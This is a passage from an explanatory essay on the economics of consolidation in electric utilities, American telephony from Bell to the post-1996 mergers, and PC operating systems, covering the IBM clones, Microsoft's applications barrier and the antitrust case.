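Some groups took money from the companies they controlled by selling them engineering, construction and management services, in some cases at profits of 50% to more than 300% of cost. State regulators usually set electricity prices to cover a utility's costs, so customers could end up paying the inflated fees. The regulators could do little about this because the parent companies operated across state lines. The arrangement resembles the exception that Farrell and Weiser describe, in which an owner whose main price is capped collects its profit in a neighbouring market.

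### Scale, law and finance

Insull attributed consolidation to efficiency. Economists call electricity supply a natural monopoly if one plant and one set of wires serve a city more cheaply than several. This reasoning led Insull to ask his industry's trade association in June 1898 to support exclusive franchises, with public bodies setting prices at cost plus a reasonable profit. He said competition frightened investors and so raised the interest utilities had to pay. Most of his colleagues disliked regulation, but they came to support it by 1907, when they had begun to fear that cities would take over their companies. Within eight years, 33 states had commissions that regulated electricity.

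In *The Origins of Political Electricity* (1996), Bradley, a free-market advocate who headed the Institute for Energy Research, considers this sequence evidence against natural monopoly. He argues that a company with a real cost advantage could keep rivals out with low prices and would have no reason to ask for legal protection. About 45 firms still had the legal right to supply electricity in Chicago in 1907. Average US prices fell from 3.36 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 2.48 cents in 1912, when few states regulated them.

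The economist Gregg Jarrell compared states that began regulating electric utilities early with those that did so later. In 1912, before regulation, utilities in the early states had prices 46% lower than in the later states, profits 38% lower and output 23% higher. This is the opposite of what we would expect if regulators had been responding to monopoly. By 1917, after regulation, prices and profits in the early states had risen and output had fallen. This suggests that utilities sought regulation where competition hurt them most.

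Jarrell's results explain the demand for regulation better than the concentration that came before it. Illinois had no commission with power over electricity until 1914, and by then Insull had controlled Chicago's supply for more than fifteen years. An efficient company may also want legal protection. Even where two sets of wires cost more than one, a newcomer may string a few wires, or merely obtain a franchise, in the hope that the existing company will buy it out. Chicago's politicians tried this. If interest is the largest cost, as Insull said, protection from such schemes makes power cheaper to produce by lowering the company's borrowing costs, whether or not the company passes on the saving. Exclusive franchises therefore probably did more to preserve local monopolies than to create them.

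Platt attributes monopoly to business decisions, public policies and consumer preferences, and rejects the idea that the technology made it inevitable. This may go too far for the local network, since a second set of wires on the same street adds cost but no customers. The argument fits the holding companies much better. A utility in Illinois could not share generators with one a thousand miles away, so neither larger plants nor load diversity can explain why one holding company owned both. Common ownership may have brought some savings through shared engineers and easier borrowing, but a utility could have hired engineers from an outside firm.

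### The 1935 Act as a test

Many of the groups had borrowed heavily and owed bond interest however little their utilities earned. Between 1929 and 1936, 53 holding companies went bankrupt. Insull's group, which had controlled about an eighth of the country's electricity, also collapsed. Congress responded with the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935. Its most disputed clause, which the industry called the "death sentence", generally limited each multistate group to a single connected system and required it to remove surplus layers of ownership. The groups fought the Act in court until the Supreme Court upheld the clause in 1946, and most had complied by the early 1950s.

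The Act changed who owned the utilities but not their machinery, so it helps show whether the groups had made them more efficient. Pérez-González, in a preliminary draft, followed 291 operating companies from 1937 to 1960. The share that belonged to a holding company fell from 86% in 1935 to 41% in 1955. Groups might have sold their worst utilities first, so simply comparing independent companies with the rest could mislead. He therefore used geography, because the law required groups to give up distant holdings. This made a company in a scattered group much more likely to become independent, whatever its prospects.

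The companies that became independent for this reason grew faster, lost less energy and produced more from the same resources than those that stayed in groups. Those whose parent had challenged the Act in court also charged customers less. This is strong evidence that the widest layer of control had not depended on efficiency. It has little bearing on the merger of neighbouring systems, which the Act allowed to remain together. Local utilities also kept their monopolies, so the Act dispersed control across the country but not within each city.

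By 1995, the SEC staff thought the Act was no longer needed because investors had other legal protections and state regulators had become stronger. The staff also thought the Act's limits on mergers prevented some savings. They preferred repeal, provided regulators could still inspect a group's accounts and internal transactions. Congress repealed the Act in 2005, effective February 2006, and gave federal and state energy regulators access to the accounts. In March 2006, Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's conglomerate, which already owned a utility in Iowa, completed its purchase of PacifiCorp, which served customers in six western states.

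### Competition among generators

Economies of scale in generation had meanwhile weakened. Between 1960 and 1970, the average size of US fuel-burning plants more than doubled, but the heat they used per kilowatt-hour fell only from about 10,800 to 10,500 Btu. An independent company could now build a plant of efficient size without supplying a whole region, but it still needed someone else's wires to reach customers.

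Congress began opening power generation to competition in 1978 with a law that required utilities to buy power from certain independent plants. Utilities produced 97% of US electricity in 1979, and their share then began to fall. A 1992 law exempted many more independent generators from the 1935 Act. In 1996, federal regulators ordered the owners of long-distance lines to carry rivals' power on the same terms as their own. Many states went further and had utilities sell their power stations or place them in separate companies. Elsewhere, including much of the Southeast, one company still usually owns both the plants and the wires. Local wires remain a monopoly with regulated prices almost everywhere.

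Competition among generators has not stopped them from merging. Constellation, the largest operator of US nuclear plants, agreed in January 2025 to buy Calpine, a large owner of gas-fired plants. It completed the purchase in January 2026, after agreeing with the Justice Department to sell several plants to preserve competition in markets where both companies operated. In August 2025, Black Hills and NorthWestern Energy, which own regulated utilities in the Great Plains and the Rocky Mountains, agreed to merge. Selling plants would not give these utilities' customers a choice of network, which they lacked even before the deal. They depend on state regulators to limit what the merged company can charge.

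## Telephony and the terms of interconnection

Unlike an electricity customer, a telephone subscriber benefits directly when others join the same network, because there are more people to call. Unless two networks connect, this network effect favours the larger one, even if the smaller offers better service at the same price. In the United States, AT&T and thousands of smaller companies fought over connection for a quarter of a century. AT&T gained control partly by refusing to connect with its direct rivals, and partly by connecting, on its own terms, with the companies those rivals needed as allies.

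### Two networks in one town

Suppose a town has 1,000 telephone subscribers, 600 on one network and 400 on another, and nobody can call between the two. Each network charges $3 a month. A new household values each subscriber it can reach at 0.6 cents a month, so the larger network is worth $3.60 to it and the smaller one $2.40. It joins the larger network. A new shopkeeper values each subscriber at 2 cents a month, which makes the networks worth $12 and $8, and so subscribes to both for $6 a month. As more households join the larger network, its lead grows and the smaller one becomes harder to sell.

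If the networks connect, either line reaches all 1,000 subscribers. The household can choose whichever company is cheaper or better, and the shopkeeper can cancel one subscription and save $3. The larger network loses the advantage of its size, so its owner has a reason to refuse to connect.

Subscribers value reaching some people more than others. Milton Mueller (1997) stresses in *Universal Service* that access to New York is no substitute for access to Chicago. A merchant whose customers are all farmers on the smaller network should join that network. A small network can therefore survive if its subscribers mostly want to call one another.

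Economies of scale, which favored large power stations, were weak or absent in local telephone service. A switchboard had to allow for 4,950 possible pairs of callers with 100 subscribers and 499,500 with 1,000. By 1881, managers at the Bell companies had found that the average cost of serving a subscriber rose as an exchange (the local office that connects calls) grew. One manager thought he would have to raise the yearly rate by $5 for every 100 new subscribers.

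Mueller therefore traces monopoly to what subscribers gained from a single network, rather than to the cost of running it. In his example, two unconnected companies each charge $5 a month. They merge, their costs rise, and the new company charges $6. Subscribers who had paid for both services save $4 a month, but those who had only one pay $1 more.

### The independent telephone companies

*Telephomania* (2014) recounts that in 1879 the Boston investors who owned Alexander Graham Bell's patents agreed to divide the market with Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, which would keep to telegraphy and leave telephony to them. Their local affiliates became the Bell System, which AT&T later headed. Bell charged these affiliates $14 a year to lease a telephone that cost about $4 to make. It concentrated on businesses in large cities and left most small towns without service. In the mid-1880s,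 its agents confiscated telephones that an Indiana farmer had bought in Canada to connect his house with a tenant's, although Bell had no line or exchange nearby.

Bell's two basic patents expired in 1893 and 1894. According to Broadband Breakfast's *The Kingsbury Commitment Promised Competition. AT&T Got 98% of Long Distance*, about 6,000 independent companies then entered the business, mostly in towns that Bell had never wired. Many later moved into Bell's cities. The Farmer's Telephone Company of Massillon, Ohio, for example, won customers in town because merchants wanted to hear from the farmers it already connected. By 1904, 60% of American cities with more than 5,000 people had two unconnected telephone systems, and about 13% of subscribers in those cities paid for both.

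Competition made telephones cheaper and more common. The average monthly rate for local service fell by more than half between 1894 and 1900. In Indianapolis, Bell had 2,286 subscribers in 1898, the year the city admitted a rival. By 1906 the rival had 9,354 and Bell had 7,670, so a customer of either company could reach more than three times as many people as before, even though the city's subscribers were split between two networks. AT&T itself found in 1909 that cities with competition had 11.2 telephones per 100 people, compared with 8.2 in cities without it. Some of that difference may exist because independents chose the more promising cities, but AT&T's staff attributed part of it to lower rates.

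The independents' share of the country's telephones peaked at roughly half in about 1907. But some independents had already connected to Bell's lines. The unconnected systems, which were the real competition, had about 37% of all telephones.

Bell refused most early requests for connection. J. W. Gleed, of Bell's Missouri and Kansas company, explained why to legislators in 1907. He imagined a Bell exchange with 6,000 subscribers and a rival with about 1,000. If the law forced them to connect, each of the rival's customers could reach 7,000 people instead of 1,000, although the rival had spent nothing to gain the other 6,000.

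Many independents opposed connection for the same reason. In 1896, a small company in Norwalk, Ohio, sued for a connection to Bell. Other independents in the state, which had wired 75 small towns, persuaded it to drop the case. They feared that if it won, Bell could demand access to their lines and offer its own customers calls to towns that only the independents served. Mueller finds that the networks stayed separate more because the companies refused to deal with each other than because their equipment was incompatible.

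### How AT&T changed its terms

Theodore Vail became president of AT&T in 1907 and campaigned for "one system, one policy, universal service". He meant that every subscriber should be able to call every other on a single network, run by AT&T and supervised by regulators, not that every home would have a cheap telephone.

Vail saw that the independents that did not compete with Bell locally could decide the contest between Bell and those that did. If they joined Bell's network, Bell's customers could call their towns without Bell having to build there. In October 1907, he made connection much easier for them by no longer requiring them to replace their telephones with ones from Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing subsidiary. The share of the non-competing independents' telephones that were connected to Bell rose from a quarter at the start of that year to 89% seven years later. AT&T continued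 to refuse connection to most companies that competed with it in the same town.

This policy broke up the alliances that rival long-distance companies depended on. The United States Telephone Company carried calls for 800 independent exchanges in Ohio, Indiana and Michigan, under 99-year contracts that forbade them to connect with any other long-distance company. In 1908, sixteen local companies broke these contracts to connect with Bell. An Ohio court ruled the next year that the contracts created a monopoly. Bell also cut its long-distance rates in selected Ohio cities. Its traffic rose by 53% and its revenue fell by only 12%, while United States Telephone lost so much business that its president decided to sell.

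AT&T bought other rivals directly. At the start of 1907, it faced a competing exchange in 59% of the cities of more than 5,000 people where it operated. By October 1913, the share had fallen to 37%. Many of the rivals' owners were willing to sell because they had set low prices in their first years and had not saved enough to replace worn-out equipment. Some had also promised their city never to raise prices.

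### The Kingsbury Commitment and the return to monopoly

AT&T's purchases brought a federal antitrust suit and calls for public ownership. On 19 December 1913, its vice-president Nathan Kingsbury made three promises in a letter to the attorney general, now known as the Kingsbury Commitment. AT&T would sell its stake in Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and let independents connect to its long-distance lines. In *Woodrow Wilson to James Clark McReynolds* (1913), President Wilson called it "very gratifying" that the company was volunteering to adapt to competition.

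The offer of connection was worth little to a competitor. It covered only exchanges more than fifty miles apart, when 95% of calls went to places within fifty miles. The caller had to pay ten cents on top of the normal charge. The banker George Perkins explained in *Interview with George Perkins, December 1913* (1913) that an independent also had to supply its own line to the nearest Bell exchange. Only Bell could carry the call from there, so independent long-distance companies could not share the business. The terms let an independent's customers call Bell's subscribers but not receive calls from them. Mueller finds no sign that any sizeable independent accepted the offer.

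The ban on purchases mattered more because it protected competition in 1,234 towns and cities, but the government soon relaxed it. *Monopoly Asserted*, from History of Computer Communications, describes how the attorney general decided in 1914 that competing local exchanges could merge, even if one of them belonged to Bell. From 1917, AT&T could buy competitors if it sold an equal number of telephones to independents elsewhere. These trades left AT&T's national share unchanged but gave each town a single telephone company.

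The Willis-Graham Act of 1921 removed the remaining obstacle by letting telephone companies merge with the approval of the Interstate Commerce Commission. The commission approved 271 of 274 purchases between 1921 and 1934. Bell's share of American telephones rose from 64% in 1921 to 83% in 1939, when it also owned 98% of the long-distance wire.

### Did refusal or connection end the rivalry?

The usual explanation for this outcome is that AT&T shut its rivals out. Cybertelecom (2017), a blog on telecommunications policy, says that the banker J. P. Morgan restricted the independents' access to finance and that AT&T refused to sell them Western Electric's superior equipment. Other accounts put most weight on AT&T's refusal to connect with the independents. Mueller, by contrast, argues that the lack of connection made both sides compete harder, because each new town or subscriber was one that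 the other side could not offer. In his view, AT&T gained the advantage when it started connecting with independents.

The two explanations imply different timing. If AT&T's refusal to interconnect defeated the independents, their network should have struggled while the refusal lasted and recovered when AT&T relaxed it. Instead, the number of telephones on systems unconnected to Bell grew from about 15,000 in 1894 to nearly 2.3 million in 1907. The table uses Mueller's figures to show what happened after AT&T changed its policy.

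| Start of year | Independent telephones (millions) | Connected to Bell | Not connected to Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1908 | 3.11 | 0.83 | 2.28 |
| 1910 | 3.47 | 1.62 | 1.85 |
| 1912 | 4.00 | 2.28 | 1.72 |
| 1914 | 4.29 | 2.88 | 1.41 |

The independents owned more telephones in 1914 than in 1908, but the network that competed with Bell had shrunk by more than a third. Counting independent companies or their customers would not show this decline. The timing also weakens the argument about equipment, because Vail allowed Western Electric to sell to independents at about the time their competing network stopped growing.

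Timing alone cannot settle the matter. A financial panic in 1907 made investors less willing to fund second networks, and AT&T was cutting prices and buying rivals during the same years. Some of Mueller's own evidence also supports the usual view. In 1910, the head of Bell's Chicago company proposed connecting with competing exchanges in four cities. AT&T's national managers refused because they feared that connection would keep the competitors alive and weaken the pressure to merge, so they evidently believed that refusing to connect with direct rivals still worked.

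Events in western New York show how strong that pressure could be. One independent group owned exchanges in both Buffalo and Jamestown. In Buffalo, where Bell had nearly three times as many subscribers, the group kept losing customers even though it installed automatic switching and advertised its lower rates. In Jamestown, where it had more subscribers than Bell, its share was rising. Both trends are what the network effect would predict.

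The usual view and Mueller's are therefore each right about part of AT&T's policy. Refusing to interconnect did little harm to the independents while they could still sign up towns that Bell had neglected. It hurt a rival much more once AT&T had connected most of the other independents, because few were left to join the rival in building a comparable network.

Mueller also doubts that rivals can stay competitive once they connect, but his evidence for this is thinner. In 1913, Wisconsin regulators ordered Bell to open its long-distance lines to a La Crosse competitor that had 4,200 local subscribers to Bell's 1,400. Bell's local customers gradually left, and its exchange closed within about four years. But the order did not connect the two local networks, so the larger one kept its advantage in local calls and gained access to Bell's long-distance service. In Janesville, also in Wisconsin,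 regulators connected both local and long-distance service, and the companies' market shares stabilised. The companies later merged, so Janesville does not show that the competition would have lasted.

Customers and regulators also influenced the outcome. Los Angeles had two systems of almost equal size, and in 1915 its voters favoured compulsory connection by 63,194 to 14,921. However, an engineer working for the city had estimated that the link would cost $400,000 to build and at least $500,000 a year to run, about a third of the two companies' combined revenue. The city pressed for a merger instead. In Ohio, the state commission rejected a new company that offered lower rates and had the support of the village it wanted to serve. Regulators often justified such decisions by saying that regulation could replace competition. Gabel, in *The Early Competitive Era in Telephone Communication,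 1893-1920*, objects that those who repeated this slogan had scarcely compared the effects of the two on prices, growth and innovation.

### The break-up of 1984

The independents of 1909 had a practical reason to doubt that connected companies could compete, because a long-distance company needs a local exchange at each end of a call, and a Bell-owned exchange could put Bell's calls through first. The break-up of AT&T tested what would happen if the owner of the local exchange had no long-distance business to favour.

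By the 1970s, microwave radio could carry calls between cities without wires strung across the country, and a company called MCI was using it to compete with AT&T. MCI still needed AT&T's local networks to reach customers. Its callers typically had to dial a local number, a personal code and then the number they wanted, more than 20 digits in all, while AT&T's customers dialled 11. The US Justice Department sued AT&T in 1974, and they settled in 1982.

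Under the settlement, which took effect on 1 January 1984, AT&T gave up its 22 local telephone companies and kept its long-distance network and its factories. Seven new regional companies took over the local networks. They could not carry long-distance calls beyond their local areas, and they had to give every long-distance company a connection as good as AT&T's. Customers could then choose any of these companies as their usual carrier and dial in the ordinary way. (The market for telephone sets and modems had opened earlier, under separate rules.)

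AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to little more than half in 1995, as MCI and Sprint built their own national networks. Prices fell too, partly because of competition but also because federal regulators cut the fees that long-distance companies paid for using local networks, from about 17 cents a minute in 1984 to about 7 cents by the early 1990s. Until 1995, they also regulated AT&T more tightly than its rivals, which made it easier for the rivals to grow.

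Even so, the result is strong evidence that connection need not end competition. Mueller notes that the 1984 rule on equal connection followed the same reasoning as the Ohio judgment of 1909, which had helped Bell. That judgment let Bell, which had local exchanges throughout the country, take allies from a smaller rival. But the 1984 settlement also separated the local companies from AT&T, so they earned nothing by steering calls to it. Local service remained a monopoly almost everywhere, since the settlement had created no second set of local wires.

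### The 1996 Act and the return of the regional companies

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 was meant to bring competition to local service. It required all telephone companies to connect with one another and made the established local companies lease parts of their networks to newcomers. In return, a regional company could sell long-distance service to its own customers once regulators agreed that it had opened its local market. Bell Atlantic was the first to qualify, in New York in December 1999. By the end of 2003, the regional companies had permission in every state they served.

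Newcomers' share of local lines rose from about 4% at the end of 1999 to about 18% at the end of 2004, but only around a quarter of those lines ran over wires they owned. The rest depended on the established companies and on the leasing prices that regulators set. In 2004, a federal appeals court struck down important parts of the leasing rules. AT&T, which leased local lines to sell households a complete service, stopped seeking new household customers that summer. Regulators then phased out the obligation to lease complete local service at low prices.

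Meanwhile the regional companies had been merging.

| Regional company in 1984 | What happened to it | Owner at the end of 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Southwestern Bell | Became SBC, bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name | AT&T |
| Pacific Telesis | Sold to SBC in 1997 | AT&T |
| Ameritech | Sold to SBC in 1999 | AT&T |
| BellSouth | Sold to the new AT&T in 2006 | AT&T |
| Bell Atlantic | Merged with GTE, a large independent, in 2000 | Verizon |
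| NYNEX | Sold to Bell Atlantic in 1997 | Verizon |
| US West | Sold to Qwest, a newer long-distance company, in 2000 | Qwest |

Verizon also bought MCI in January 2006, so the two largest local companies now owned what had been the two largest long-distance companies. Qwest later became part of CenturyLink, now called Lumen.

The old company names returned, but the old monopoly did not. In 2026, about three-quarters of American adults live in homes with no landline, and cable companies sell both telephone and Internet service over their own wires. Customers can keep their number when they switch companies, and any telephone can call any other. The network effect that drew Buffalo's subscribers to Bell therefore no longer gives a large telephone company much advantage over a small one.

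Concentration is now greatest in mobile service, where Verizon, AT&T and T-Mobile own the only three nationwide networks. Cable companies such as Comcast and Charter also sell mobile service, but mainly by renting capacity on Verizon's network. Ownership of local lines has also continued to consolidate. Verizon completed its purchase of Frontier in January 2026, regaining many of the local lines it had sold to Frontier in 2010 and 2016. AT&T agreed in 2025 to buy most of Lumen's home-fibre business, which includes networks in cities that US West once served.

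### Technology, law or merger policy?

Local and long-distance companies merged largely because of changes in technology. Mobile companies began to sell nationwide calling for one monthly price in the late 1990s, and with Internet calls, distance had almost no effect on cost. Companies that sold only long-distance calls had less and less to offer, especially after a surge in fibre construction lowered the price of carrying traffic. The 1996 Act let the regional companies respond by selling both services.

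Neither technology nor the Act explains why seven regional companies became three. SBC's customers in Texas could already call California before it bought Pacific Telesis, so the purchase did not give them anyone new to reach. The companies expected savings in purchasing and administration, but those savings did not oblige regulators to approve the deals. Federal regulators allowed Bell Atlantic to buy NYNEX, the local company in New York, even though they had identified Bell Atlantic as one of the most likely new competitors there.

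The authorities' decisions also changed over time. In 1997, when AT&T and SBC were discussing a merger, Reed Hundt, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, called such a merger unthinkable. The commission approved one eight years later. By then AT&T was a much weaker competitor, partly because the leasing rules had changed, so the case against the merger was weaker too.

Mobile service provides a clearer comparison, because the authorities blocked one merger and allowed another. In 2011, the Justice Department sued to stop AT&T from buying T-Mobile. AT&T gave up, and the country kept four national mobile networks for almost another decade. In 2019, the department agreed to let T-Mobile buy Sprint if Dish, a satellite-television company, received help building a new fourth network. Dish's parent company agreed in 2025 to sell much of the radio spectrum meant for that network, and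 its mobile customers now rely largely on AT&T's network.

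## Personal-computer operating systems and ownership of the interface

An operating system manages a computer's hardware and supplies functions, such as saving a file, that other programs can use. Like a telephone network, it becomes more useful as more people use it (a network effect), but mainly because a popular system has more programs to run. In the 1980s, dozens of companies began making computers based on IBM's 1981 personal computer. Competition made the machines cheap, but most ran an operating system owned by Microsoft.

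### Why IBM used other companies' parts

IBM led the market for large business computers and usually designed both the hardware and the software itself. By the late 1970s, its customers were also buying small computers from Apple and others. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) explains that IBM entered this market with bought-in parts to save time. A standard design for office PCs was about to emerge, and IBM wanted it to be its own. Senior managers gave a small group in Boca Raton, Florida, less than a year to produce a machine, when IBM's normal methods might have taken two or three years. They also let the group work almost as a separate company, because a recent mid-sized computer had sold badly after other divisions insisted on compromises.

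IBM's group chose Intel's 8088 processor over the superior 8086 because the 8088 worked with components that other small computers already used. For the operating system, IBM first approached the maker of CP/M, the leading system for small computers, but the company's owner feared giving away secrets. IBM then turned to Microsoft, a firm of 32 people at the time, which bought a similar system from another Seattle company and renamed it MS-DOS.

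The project's director, Philip Estridge, admired the expansion slots in Apple's computer, which let owners add circuit boards from other firms. Langlois recounts that Estridge insisted that IBM's machine have them too. IBM also published its circuit diagrams and a full listing of its start-up code to help other companies make boards and programs for the PC.

IBM let Microsoft keep the right to license MS-DOS to other computer makers and let Intel keep the right to sell them the same processor. Few people at IBM foresaw how valuable these rights would be. Four months before the launch, the company estimated that it would sell 241,683 PCs over five years, but it later shipped 250,000 in a single month.

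### How rivals copied the start-up code

Rivals could buy every important part of IBM's personal computer except the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program stored on a chip. The BIOS starts the computer and passes instructions between the operating system and hardware such as the keyboard. Many programs for the IBM computer relied on the BIOS directly, so a computer without an equivalent could not run them reliably. IBM had published the code but owned the copyright, so rivals could not legally copy it without permission.

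Copyright protects the way a program is written but not what it does. Compaq, a new company in Texas, used this distinction in a clean-room design. One team studied IBM's BIOS and described what each function did, including the instructions it accepted and the results it returned. A second team, whose members had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from that description. If parts of the two programs looked alike, Compaq could show that nobody had copied them.

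Compaq shipped its first IBM-compatible computer in 1983. The following year, Phoenix Technologies began selling its own clean-room BIOS to any computer maker. A newcomer could then buy everything it needed to build a "clone", a computer that ran the same programs as IBM's.

### Many machine makers and one operating system

By 1986, other companies made more than half of the IBM-compatible computers sold, and by 1988 IBM's worldwide share was 24.5%. Clone makers bought much the same parts, so they competed mainly on price and service. Langlois notes that few of them prospered consistently. Dell was the main exception, because it organised its suppliers and deliveries unusually well. Hewlett-Packard bought Compaq, and in late 2004 IBM sold its PC business to the Chinese company Lenovo.

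*Ownership of an interface* is the power to change the interface and to decide who may supply the product on one side of it. The PC had several interfaces, and who owned them explains much of the difference between the layers.

| Interface | Owner | Could rivals supply a substitute? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS | IBM | Yes, through clean-room copies | Many computer makers |
| Expansion slots | IBM at first, later an industry group | Yes | Many makers of add-on boards |
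| Processor instructions | Intel | Yes, but only a few firms had the skills and rights | Intel in the lead, with AMD as its main rival |
| Operating-system functions | Microsoft | Only with great difficulty | One dominant supplier |

Nobody needed Microsoft's permission to use its interface and write programs for Windows, the graphical system that gradually replaced MS-DOS. Like the owner of a games console, Microsoft gained from a wide choice of programs. But the interface was largely closed to companies that wanted to sell a different operating system, and they could not easily make theirs run programs written for Windows.

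The BIOS was much easier to copy than Windows because it was small and changed little. It filled eight kilobytes in the original PC. Windows contained thousands of functions by the late 1990s, and Microsoft kept adding more. IBM spent heavily in the mid-1990s trying to copy part of Windows for its own operating system, OS/2, and failed.

IBM had also tried to regain control of the hardware. In the late 1980s it introduced the PS/2, with new proprietary slots that did not accept existing boards. Few buyers needed the new design. Compaq and other makers agreed on an alternative that accepted old boards, and IBM could not make customers switch to its own design. Owning a new version of an interface gives a company little control if customers can keep buying an older version from others.

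### The applications barrier to entry

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson, who heard the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's 1999 *Findings of Fact* why a new operating system could not succeed as the clones had. He called the obstacle the "applications barrier to entry."

A program written for one operating system does not usually run on another until its developer adapts, or "ports", it. Writing and porting are expensive, but each extra copy costs almost nothing, so developers write first for the system with the most users. Users prefer the system with the most programs, partly because they may later want programs they do not need now. Their choice enlarges that system's lead and gives other developers more reason to write for it.

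Suppose porting a program costs $500,000, one user in a hundred buys it, and the developer earns $20 on each sale. The developer would earn $20 million on a system with 100 million users, but only $400,000 on a new system with 2 million users, which is less than the cost of porting. If thousands of developers ported their programs at the same time, the new system might attract 10 million users, and each developer would earn $2 million. But a developer that moves first loses money unless the others follow, so they all wait. The new system's maker could pay for the porting, but porting 10,000 programs would cost $5 billion.

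Jackson also described an opposing incentive. The first company to offer a spreadsheet on a new system has no competitors there, so even a small market can be worthwhile. This incentive disappears once each main category has a program. The system may then have enough programs to survive in a niche but too few to attract most users.

Microsoft had supplied more than 90% of operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs every year for a decade. Its share would still have been well above 80% if Jackson had included Apple's system in the market. His figures for the main systems follow.

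| Operating system | Programs available | Users or market share |
|---|---|---|
| Windows | More than 70,000 | At least 95% of the market for Intel-compatible PCs |
| Mac OS | More than 12,000 | Outside that market, as it ran only on Apple's computers |
| OS/2 Warp | About 2,500 at its peak | 10% of the market at its peak |
| BeOS | About 1,000 | About 750,000 users, almost all of whom also had Windows |
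| Linux | No figure | 10 to 15 million users, most of whom ran it on servers |

Computer makers depended on Windows as much as users did. IBM calculated in 1995 that its PC business would lose 70% to 90% of its sales if it did not install Windows 95, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's extract from the findings, *The Applications Barrier to Entry* (2006). At the time, IBM still hoped that OS/2 could compete with Windows.

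The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, disputed the figure of 70,000 programs. After removing duplicates and programs for other systems from Amazon's list of productivity software, it counted no more than 1,300 Windows programs. Amazon's list probably left out much specialised business software, but the objection has some merit, since a rival would not need to match every Windows program. Still, the barrier existed whatever the exact total, because someone who bought OS/2 could not be confident that it would run a particular program, or that the developer would release the next version for it.

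### Network effect or conduct?

The applications barrier can protect an operating system even if its owner competes fairly, but Microsoft also acted against its rivals. The case of DR DOS, a competing system in the early 1990s, helps separate the effects of the barrier from those of Microsoft's conduct. DR DOS could run programs written for MS-DOS, so it faced little of that barrier. But many computer makers had contracts that required them to pay Microsoft for every machine they shipped, even those without MS-DOS. A maker that installed DR DOS would therefore have paid for two operating systems. Microsoft agreed to stop using such contracts in 1994, when the Justice Department sued.

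The larger case, which began in 1998, concerned products that might have removed the barrier. Netscape's web browser and Sun Microsystems' Java ran on several operating systems and provided functions that developers could use in their programs. Engineers call such products middleware because they sit between the operating system and the applications. If developers came to rely on middleware, their programs would run on any computer that had it, and users could choose an operating system on price and quality alone. Microsoft responded by promoting its own browser, Internet Explorer, and making Netscape's harder to distribute.

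In *United States v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit agreed that Microsoft had a monopoly and had broken the law to keep it, but did not find all of the company's conduct illegal.

| What Microsoft did | What the appeal court decided |
|---|---|
| Stopped computer makers from removing icons or changing the start-up sequence | Unlawful |
| Stopped them from automatically replacing the whole Windows desktop with another interface | Lawful |
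| Made Internet Explorer hard to remove and mixed its code with that of Windows | Unlawful |
| Made Windows sometimes open Internet Explorer when the user had chosen another browser | Not liable, because the government did not rebut its technical reasons |
| Gave Internet Explorer to Internet providers free and paid them for signing up customers who used it | Lawful |
| Gave Internet providers a place on the Windows desktop if they promoted its browser and limited their use of Netscape's | Unlawful |

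The licence terms mattered because pre-installation was one of the two cheapest ways to distribute a browser. A PC maker whose licence barred it from removing Internet Explorer was less likely to add Netscape's browser, since having two browsers would confuse some customers and lead to expensive support calls. The appeal judges rejected Microsoft's argument that copyright gave it an unlimited right to impose these terms.

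They also rejected Jackson's finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolise browsers, because the government had not properly defined that market or shown what would keep rivals out. They told the lower court to reconsider a separate claim that Microsoft had illegally tied its browser to Windows, using a test more favourable to the company, but the government later dropped that claim.

Judge Jackson had ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one for operating systems and one for applications. The appeal judges cancelled the order because he had held no hearing on the disputed facts about the remedy and had given secret interviews to reporters during the case. They also warned that a break-up required clearer proof that Microsoft's conduct had preserved its monopoly, a link they had only inferred. Jackson had found too little evidence that Netscape and Java would already have created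 real competition if Microsoft had not interfered with them.

The applications barrier is therefore the better-supported explanation for Windows' dominance in the 1990s. Microsoft's conduct may have prolonged that dominance by weakening the products most likely to end it, but the court had no reliable way to estimate how much longer it lasted as a result.

Microsoft and the Justice Department settled in November 2001, and a new judge approved most of the terms a year later. Microsoft could no longer punish computer makers for shipping rival software. It had to offer the largest makers uniform licence terms, let makers and users hide its browser, and disclose the Windows functions that its own middleware used. Massachusetts sought stricter terms, but an appeal court rejected its challenge in June 2004. *U.S. v. Microsoft* (2005), by Evans, Nichols and Schmalensee, notes that this appeared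 to end the litigation. Schmalensee had testified for Microsoft. The settlement gave computer makers more freedom but left Microsoft the sole owner of Windows. Its last terms expired in 2011.

### Why IBM and Microsoft struggled in the next market

IBM could not turn its control of large computers into control of PCs, and Microsoft later had a similar problem with the Internet. Bresnahan and colleagues blame these problems on *diseconomies of scope*, costs that arise when two businesses must share something, such as a company's reputation, but need different things from it. They offer this in place of the common explanation that successful firms neglect a new product for fear of losing sales of the old one.

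IBM's large customers paid for reliability, while the PC market rewarded speed and low prices. At first, IBM's name helped sell PCs. Then the PCjr, a home computer, failed publicly in 1984, and a later model had faulty disk drives. Other divisions complained that such mistakes damaged the reputation they depended on. IBM's own sales force was also competing with shops that sold the same PCs. By early 1985, senior managers had ended the PC group's independence. New models then took longer to appear, and Compaq was the first to sell a PC with Intel's 80386 processor.

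The timing supports only part of this explanation. Clone makers had more than half of the market by 1986, a year after the reorganisation, so IBM probably lost much of its share because anyone could copy its design. The reorganisation better explains why IBM failed to lead the design of later machines.

Microsoft also set up a separate group for its browser, which grew to more than 4,000 people. The managers of Windows worried that a browser based on open standards would weaken their product, and they eventually gained control over it. Microsoft beat Netscape, but Bresnahan and colleagues observed in 2012 that Microsoft had little part in the most profitable new web businesses, such as search and social networking. They acknowledge that nobody can say with confidence what would have happened if IBM had chosen differently, and two companies are a small sample. Both companies, however, kept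 the lead in their older businesses, IBM in large computers and Microsoft in PC operating systems, even as other firms took the lead in the newer markets.

### Linux on desktops and servers

No company owns Linux, an operating system that the Finnish student Linus Torvalds began in 1991. Its licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, as long as they share their changes when they distribute an altered version. If only legal ownership of Windows had protected Microsoft, Linux should have been a serious threat to it on every kind of computer.

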